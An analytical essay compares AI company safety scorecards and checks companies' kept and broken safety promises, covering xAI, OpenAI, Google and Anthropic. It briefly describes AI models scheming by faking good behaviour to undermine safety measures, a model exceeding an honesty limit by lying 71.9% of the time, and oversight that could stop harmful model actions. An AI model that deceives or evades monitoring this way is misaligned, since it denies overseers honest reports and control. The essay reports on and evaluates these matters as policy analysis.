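The first edition graded six companies. According to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have therefore improved since then.

The improvement seems to have stopped. Between December 2025 and July 2026, scores fell for seven of the eight companies graded both times and rose only for Meta. The changes among the top-scoring companies were tiny. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. If four reviewers grade a domain, one of them can move the overall score by 0.04 by giving a B instead of a C. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than half a point, which is much too large a drop to explain this way.

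The two editions also differ in method. The second had two new indicators on harms and one new reviewer, and it assessed different flagship models. xAI stopped answering the survey, and its Information Sharing grade fell from a C to a D. The lower grade may reflect less openness rather than less safety.

Some domain grades moved in surprising directions. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−, although the company had since withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers praised the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. Either they thought these strengths outweighed the lost promise, or they disagreed about how much the promise mattered.

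### What readers cannot check

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A C+ could come from four reviewers who all gave a C+, or from two who gave a B+ and two who gave a D+, since both average 2.3. Wang and colleagues published their rate of agreement, and SaferAI published its reasoning for every score. The institute publishes neither, and it doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain.

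Reviewers disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping them consistent. It could keep the reviewers anonymous and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, which would let readers judge whether a gap between two companies is meaningful.

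The summaries can also conflict with the evidence. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, but the institute's evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, which looks better than OpenAI's practice.

Having to take company statements as true matters most when only insiders could check them. Google DeepMind, for example, said in the survey that it vets outside testers for independence and that their pay doesn't depend on their conclusions. The institute cannot inspect the contracts to verify this.

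The index has no indicator for spending on weight security. The institute says it looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company can carefully measure its model's hacking ability and still protect the weights poorly against theft. Another sheet describes the weights of several flagship models as "protected", but in context this only means that the company has not released them.

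The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index beside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject such a ban and still test and guard its models well, so this indicator measures agreement with a policy more than it measures safety practice.

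Its effect on the results is probably small. With equal weights it would be worth at most 0.07 points. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to have signed, and Z.ai still got a D for Information Sharing.

The choice of reviewers could matter more. The institute selects them, and some are prominent advocates, such as Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute says it chose people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgments. People who have studied a danger closely are often the most worried about it, so excluding them would deprive the panel of expertise. A panel of worried experts would probably grade every company more harshly, which makes the ranking of the companies more trustworthy than the grades themselves.

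### Comparing Chinese companies

American companies often make voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies more often follow laws, official standards and drafts of future rules. A panel that looked only for voluntary commitments would therefore underrate Chinese companies. To reduce this problem, the institute gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The guide distinguishes national laws, which can carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, from local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and general policy guidance. Reviewers decide for themselves whether, for example, a draft standard in China should count as much as an American company's promise.

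The guide helps mainly with ordinary harms. All three Chinese companies get a "Yes" on watermarking because a 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. This treats a legal duty as proof of compliance, although the same sheet mentions that the government has taken action against companies that didn't comply. The three companies' entries on incident reporting are identical. They describe rules on removing and reporting unlawful content, but not what any of the companies has done.

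The guide contains much less on extreme risks. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangers of large models, but its section on what companies must evaluate covers only cyberattacks. All three Chinese companies got an F for Risk Assessment, and a better understanding of Chinese law probably would not have changed those grades.

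The grading may still be somewhat unfair to Chinese companies. Chinese rules require them to carry out security assessments before release, but the panel can't give credit for assessments that only a regulator sees. Reviewers also criticised the companies' reliance on the state, calling it "complete passivity" on existential safety. This is reasonable if the state has no rules on the subject, but it means that a Chinese company gets credit for following the law in some domains and criticism for it in another.

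### Open models and Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in its first appearance. In response, the company told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark, the institute's chair, told AFP that he was very disappointed by the result and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response. The lack of a response explains some of the missing evidence, but it does not settle whether the framework suits Mistral's approach.

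The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases the model's weights can hardly score well on it. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released their flagship models without any protection against this.

But most of the 37 indicators apply equally to open models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities, invite outside testers and adopt a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. Testing before release is arguably more important for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. One indicator favours open models, since the institute counts the ability to run a model privately as good for users' privacy.

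The benchmark results do not support Mistral either. Its model came last on all four benchmark indicators among the eight companies with results. Z.ai also releases its flagship's weights, yet its model scored highest on AIR-Bench, which measures how reliably models refuse requests that laws and company policies prohibit. If anything, such benchmarks overstate the safety of open models, because they test the safeguards before anyone has tried to remove them.

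The top four companies all had closed flagship models, but Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, both warned Krishan in interviews against concluding that closed development is safer. Both xAI, whose flagship is closed, and DeepSeek, whose flagship is open, failed. Tegmark also said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have been in the field the longest, but he declined to speculate about which.

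## Weights, and why trackers rank companies differently

On the Future of Life Institute's panel, each reviewer decides privately how much weight to give each indicator. Zach Stein-Perlman set the weights alone for his scorecard, AI Lab Watch, and published them. He launched the scorecard in 2024 and rebuilt it a year later. He listed actions that companies could take to make a catastrophe less likely, and gave each company a percentage based on public information about whether it was taking them.

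### The weights in AI Lab Watch

The rebuilt version has seven categories. The table shows their weights and the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) gave on 13 July 2025, two months before the last update.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
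| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
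| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A scheming model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare for this, especially when they use models internally. If they can't reliably prevent scheming, they should be able to catch some of the scheming models. Extreme security means protecting weights and code even from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Planning means preparing in case dangerous abilities arrive soon and are hard to make safe.

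No company got more than 8% on scheming or 5% on extreme security. These two categories make up a third of the total, so they lower every company's score. Both are about preparing for models more capable than those of 2025. A company that could already keep out ordinary criminals might still get 0% for extreme security.

Stein-Perlman based the weights on how important each category was for safety at the time and on how much its criteria revealed about a company. The published weights combine the two, so extreme security may count for only 12% because he thought it less important than scheming, or because outsiders can learn so little about it.

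He had run into this problem with the first version. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, his 2024 launch post, said that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but replied that security quality was hard to capture with objective criteria based on public information. So by his own account, the scorecard probably underrated Google on security.

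A commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had a broader objection to the first version. The site's stated subject was extreme risks, but the commenter thought it was mainly about AI systems escaping human control. Having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) earned a company twice as many points as red-teaming. The commenter believed two other sections rewarded much the same work again, and that the risk assessment criteria prioritized scheming over biological weapons. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he disagreed on some facts, but he did not defend the balance between the risks.

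The 2025 version still gives scheming more weight than misuse prevention. The objection is weaker there, because risk assessment includes experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, and securing a model's weights also keeps it away from criminals. The difference also has little effect on the results. Swapping the two category weights would give Anthropic 28%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 18%. Dropping scheming would give them 34%, 24% and 21%. These calculations don't rule out bias in the criteria within each category.

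Stein-Perlman (2025) also had doubts about the numbers, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great" about them and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then displayed so many of them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant, and nobody replied. Going by the arithmetic, Anthropic's 27% is the share of the available credit it earned on Stein-Perlman's list. The score doesn't estimate how much danger the company has removed, and a company could rank first and still pose an unacceptable risk.

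### Whether test results support a company's conclusions

A company can get credit for testing its models even if the results don't support what it concludes from them. Stein-Perlman built his companion site, AI Safety Claims, to look for this problem. He read what each company reported about its tests for dangerous capabilities and checked whether the company had explained why the results meant the model was safe enough.

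Stein-Perlman uses OpenAI's account of its biology tests as one example in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025). OpenAI's latest model card at the time was for o3, released in April 2025. The company said its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, and Stein-Perlman objected that it had not justified this claim.

To justify the claim, OpenAI would have had to say at what test scores it would consider a model a meaningful help to a novice, and why. Without such a threshold, a high score might mean that the model could guide a novice, or only that it knew the written material. OpenAI may have had good reasons to prefer the second, more reassuring interpretation, but readers could not check those reasons or tell what result would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion.

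Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies often reported that their models did well on biology and hacking tests without explaining why these results indicated safety. He also thought they did too little to bring out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

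His criticism shows only that OpenAI had not made its case, not that o3 was dangerous. Later events partly support him. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post he wrote a few months afterwards, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The companies said they relied on classifiers to block harmful answers and on security to stop extremists from stealing the weights. But they were talking about their latest models, so they could still have been right about earlier ones.

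Stein-Perlman was probably too pessimistic about how companies would use their tests. In a June 2025 post, he predicted that the results would have little effect on safeguards or release decisions. But by their own account, all three companies strengthened their safeguards that year because of their test results. Once a company concedes that a model may be dangerous, outsiders mainly need to know whether the safeguards work. He had planned to extend the site AI Safety Claims to cover safeguards, but he later stopped updating it.

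*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark evaluations, and recommends more transparency in the areas where companies still disclose little. Better reporting would make Stein-Perlman's kind of analysis easier but would not replace it, because a company can describe a test fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

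### Coverage, measurement and weights

Trackers can disagree about a company because they cover different things, measure the same things differently, or give them different weights. This division comes from *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), a study of the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that many investors use to judge companies. The paper calls the three causes scope, measurement and weight.

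Two agencies' ratings of a company differ in scope if one agency rates the company's lobbying and the other ignores it. They differ in measurement if both agencies rate labour practices, but one looks for a written policy and the other counts incidents. They differ in weight if both agencies give the same scores for lobbying and labour practices, but labour counts for more in one agency's overall rating.

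The researchers sorted 709 indicators from the agencies into a common set of categories to make them comparable. They found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement among six prominent agencies, scope for 38%, and weight for only 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories.

The comparison with AI trackers is broadly sound, because raters in both fields turn information that comes largely from the companies into a single score for something nobody can observe directly. But the percentages don't apply to AI trackers. The main trackers have only a handful of companies in common, far too few for a similar calculation.

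Scope and measurement are also harder to separate for AI. Berg and colleagues treat a policy and an outcome as two ways of measuring the same attribute. On that view, a promise to test models and a published test result both measure how well a company tests. But SaferAI deliberately scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks, so its difference from AI Lab Watch could equally be one of scope.

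A rater effect is plausible for AI trackers, though nobody seems to have tested for it. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as a careful company may give it the benefit of the doubt on whistleblowing as well as on safety research. Anthropic led five of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, either because of such an effect or because it really did better. The institute could test this by having some reviewers grade the evidence with the companies' names removed, although experts would often guess which company they were grading.

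### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. For comparison, its researchers quoted AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. The quoted Google DeepMind score is one point lower than the one in the July table.

In the July scores, Google DeepMind led Meta by about 16 points, and 70% of that gap came from risk assessment and safety research. Risk assessment contributed 7.6 points, since Google DeepMind was 28 percentage points ahead in a category with a weight of 27%. Safety research contributed 3.9 points.

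Stein-Perlman gave companies up to 14% of the total points for publishing research that helps others make AI safer, while SaferAI's criteria don't cover such research.

Both trackers cover tests for dangerous capabilities but measure them differently. Google DeepMind published reports on its tests. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for dangerous biology and hacking abilities but did not share the results, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. That is probably much of the reason AI Lab Watch gave Meta 1% for risk assessment.

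SaferAI, which read only the frameworks, gave Meta credit for its threat scenarios and monitoring plans. It marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording, such as the statement that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Weights explain almost none of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta at AI Lab Watch. Giving all seven categories equal weight would leave Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 4%. Google DeepMind did better than Meta in every category, and in all six domains of the July 2026 index, so no set of weights could have put Meta ahead in either.

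The institute's reviewers even preferred Google DeepMind's safety framework, although they used SaferAI's indicators. Since the two assessments covered almost the same things, the reviewers must have judged the texts or weighted the indicators differently from SaferAI, or read newer versions of the frameworks.

The results from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are therefore compatible. Meta had a slightly more explicit framework, while Google DeepMind had shown outsiders much more of its testing and research. For anyone worried about extreme risks, Google DeepMind's lead is probably more important, because it is much larger and rests partly on work the company had done.

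### What other weights would do to SaferAI's ranking

Weights matter more in SaferAI's ranking, because many companies do well in one dimension and badly in another. Google DeepMind is fourth of twelve on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, but tenth on risk governance. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. The next table, calculated from SaferAI's rounded scores, shows how the ranking would change if one dimension counted for half and the other three for a sixth each.

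| Company | Rank with equal weights | Rank with half on risk treatment | Rank with half on risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| xAI | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Magic, Naver and Cohere stay in the bottom three throughout.

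Google DeepMind could rank fourth or eighth, depending on whether one gives more weight to safeguards or to who makes decisions. Both are reasonable priorities. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon might emphasise the safeguards a company plans to use, while someone who expects those plans to change might care more about who can overrule a bad decision.

The scores change much less than the ranks. With half the weight on governance, Google DeepMind gets 17.7%, less than three points behind Microsoft in fourth place. Raising the weight of risk treatment from a quarter to a third would be enough to reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind.

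Even Anthropic's first place depends on the weights. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation, and it would rank first if either dimension got half the weight. But no choice of weights could move Magic, Naver or Cohere from the bottom of the ranking past Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies score higher than those three in all four dimensions.

### How closely the rankings agree

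Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Of the five, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. SaferAI ranks Meta third and Google DeepMind fourth, while the index reverses those two.

Spearman's rank correlation expresses how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

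ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The difference is 1 for Meta and Google DeepMind and 0 for the other three, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9.

Five companies are too few for this high correlation to prove much. Two rankings drawn at random would agree at least this closely about once in 24 attempts. Small differences in score also have a large effect on the correlation. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind one more point than Meta instead of one fewer, the correlation would be 1. If SaferAI had instead swapped the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also one point apart, the correlation would be 0.8.

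The trackers also used evidence from different dates. Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework after SaferAI had scored it but before the institute's evidence cut-off. Some of the disagreement between the trackers could therefore reflect real changes at the companies, and some of the agreement could be coincidental, with one tracker scoring an old document and the other judging newer conduct.

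Adding more companies might help less than expected, because the other four companies in the index have no published safety framework for SaferAI to score. If SaferAI gave them all zero, the correlation would probably rise, but mostly because both trackers give low scores to companies that publish very little. The higher correlation would tell readers nothing more about whether the trackers can distinguish a good safety programme from a mediocre one.

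For the same five companies, AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the index but only 0.7 with SaferAI's scores. AI Lab Watch and the index both consider research and published tests, so this fits the explanation that rankings differ because of what trackers cover and how they measure it, though the sample is only five companies.

### Why agreement does not make a score valid

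Even perfect agreement between trackers would not show that they were right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a book chapter on evaluating AI, explains that people who use a score to rank AI labs or certify a system as safe are treating it as a statement about a property they can't observe directly. The score is valid for that purpose if it reflects that property. Two trackers that agree may both be measuring how safely a company behaves, or just how much it writes about safety.

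One way to check whether scores are valid is to compare them with what happens later. For example, investors can see whether borrowers with good credit ratings default less often. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome of this kind, and for that reason Berg (2025), in an article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects them to keep diverging. Trackers of extreme risk are in a worse position, because waiting for the outcome that is most important to predict would be too dangerous.

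The trackers also share sources. The Future of Life Institute relies on SaferAI and Stein-Perlman for only a limited part of its grades. The larger problem is that all the trackers depend on what the companies publish. If a company overstated the results of its safeguard tests, several trackers could rate it too highly, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible.

Trackers also share assumptions, such as the usefulness of capability thresholds. If thresholds turned out to do little good, all the trackers that gave companies credit for them would have scored those companies too high.

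Shared errors limit what readers can gain by averaging several trackers. Suppose that each tracker's score has a random error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and that the errors of any two trackers have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in the average of n trackers is:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Averaging three trackers' scores reduces the error variance by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8. Nobody knows the true value of r for AI trackers. If all three overrate a company by ten points for the same reason, the average also overrates it by ten points.

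Making trackers use the same method would remove much of the disagreement but could make the scores worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) believe that noisy ESG ratings still contain useful information, particularly about stock returns. But they oppose standardising the ratings, arguing that this would entrench an imperfect measure, let companies learn to manipulate it, and discourage research on better ones. If every AI tracker adopted SaferAI's criteria, for example, a company could improve its position in every ranking by rewriting a single document.

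Standardising what companies disclose is more promising. Berg thinks this would help ESG ratings but warns that regulating how raters interpret the information may hinder innovation. For AI, a common set of facts about each company's tests and safeguards would reduce disagreements over measurement, and trackers could still decide which practices matter most.

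## Comparing what companies did with what they had promised

Most of the scores so far rest on what companies have written. Outsiders can sometimes check those statements against events, because a deadline has passed, a model has come out or a test has gone wrong. A company may fail to keep a promise, release a model without the report it promised, argue over what its own wording meant, or rewrite the promise.

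### Missed deadlines and broken limits

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France, and anyone can check whether they did. Stelling and colleagues counted six signatories without a published framework. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its old name, Zhipu), still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's index doesn't cover the other four, so the total by then could have been anywhere from two to six.

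A count like this gives full credit to companies that published late. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors how AI companies change and break their safety policies. It describes xAI's framework of February 2025 as a draft made up largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline. SaferAI's study counts xAI among the twelve companies with a framework and does not adjust its score for the delay.

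xAI's August version did contain something rare, a numerical limit that outsiders could check. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, since they act on a computer and don't just talk. Her point is a good one, and a limit means little if the company can decide at release which models it covers. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just inside the limit. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed this particular test, and the number alone can't distinguish the two.

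Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken its promise only because the promise included a number. If a company promises only that the models it deploys will have "acceptable" honesty, outsiders can't tell whether a release breaks that promise. Lists of broken promises therefore tend to overrepresent companies that made precise ones.

### Models released before their reports

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, people tracking companies' promises could easily notice, but they could much more easily overlook a card that was published late or covered an earlier model.

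Google may not have kept its promise when it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. Its safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that the results supported the release.

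Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the Deep Think update, with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Gallagher infers this from the timing, and Google's answers contradict it. Even if the inference is right, Google may have kept its promise to test, since the passage Gallagher quotes is about running evaluations, not publishing them. During that week, though, the public had only a spokesperson's word that Google had done the testing.

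A tracker updated twice a year would show that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a card, but not whether the card was late. To catch delays, it would have to include the dates of each release and the matching report. Even a week's delay matters because the report is most useful at the start, when outsiders could still object to the release. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't take them back when the report reveals a problem.

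### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for extra safeguards. Most of these deal with theft and misuse by criminals, but one line calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". This means that if OpenAI's staff use such a model widely, the company needs protection against the model pursuing aims that nobody gave it, for example through oversight that can stop a harmful action.

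The Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued this also broke SB 53, under which large developers in California must follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

OpenAI bases its reading on the column beside the disputed line, which describes the danger that a model able to get past restrictions or monitoring might leave the company unable to keep track of all its other risks. The framework mentions this danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. The company concedes that the wording is "ambiguous"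 and promises to clarify it.

The critics point out that the requirement itself contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that it didn't look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The April 2025 AI Lab Watch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more useful because it predates the dispute, so its author had no side to take. It summarised the rule for High cybersecurity as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy, though it added the word "probably".

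Other parts of the framework offer support for both readings. OpenAI has no misalignment requirement for models that are High in biology, where the description of the danger doesn't mention autonomy either. This suggests that OpenAI did have autonomy in mind when it wrote the cybersecurity line. But a separate table already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model at High or above, so the cybersecurity line would add little if it applied only to autonomous models. On the wording alone, the critics have the stronger case, though OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it intended.

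OpenAI did not claim to have met the standard. It wrote in the system card that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not prevent harm well enough for a report on safeguards for internal use. So if the line applied, the company had not done what the line required.

Even on OpenAI's reading, whether it kept its promise depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line, and on the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. This doesn't prove the group right, because topping a benchmark is very different from running a cyberattack unsupervised.

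More awkwardly for OpenAI, it handled similar uncertainty about hacking in the opposite way. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but assumed it did because it couldn't rule that out. With autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the misalignment requirement would have been triggered on either reading.

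Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the matter before the release, because the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This objection is hard to rebut, because OpenAI published its explanation alongside the model the rule was supposed to govern. A tracker could fairly record that the safeguards were missing and that OpenAI explained its rule late, and mark the alleged breach as disputed.

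### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a kind of pause commitment from its first version in September 2023. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language.

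The table draws on a comparison by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
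| Protecting model weights from theft by states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

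Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and now promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but by the time one is finished, more powerful models are available. Governments have also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Finally, one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security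 agencies.

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Its underlying worry is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also said the old rules created pressure inside the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Gallagher notes that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Two announcements in February 2026 suggest that the company was close to facing such a decision. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make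 a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, but version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. So although the timing looks bad, Anthropic hadn't used the uncertainty to avoid producing the report.

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression. In the LessWrong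 discussion of his post, one commenter maintained that the old text had clearly read as unconditional.

The old versions support Karnofsky more than many readers realised, but the exception also grew over time. According to Williams and Freund, in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which left the promise much weaker than its headline suggested.

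Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that a company that doesn't intend to pause should say so, and that the Risk Reports are valuable because they explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with a model. They remain concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If a Risk Report concludes that the danger is too high and the company carries on anyway, the report will cause much less alarm than a pause would have. They also say that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

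### Similar retreats at other companies

The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's version of this condition is comparatively strict. Under its 2025 framework, the company may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last requirement could allow large reductions, since almost any safeguards are more protective than none. The limit on overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets it.

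Meanwhile, in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute objects that these statements apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause. Outsiders could have held a company to its old promise whatever others did, but they have nothing to check under the new statements until an international agreement exists.

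### Which version to score against

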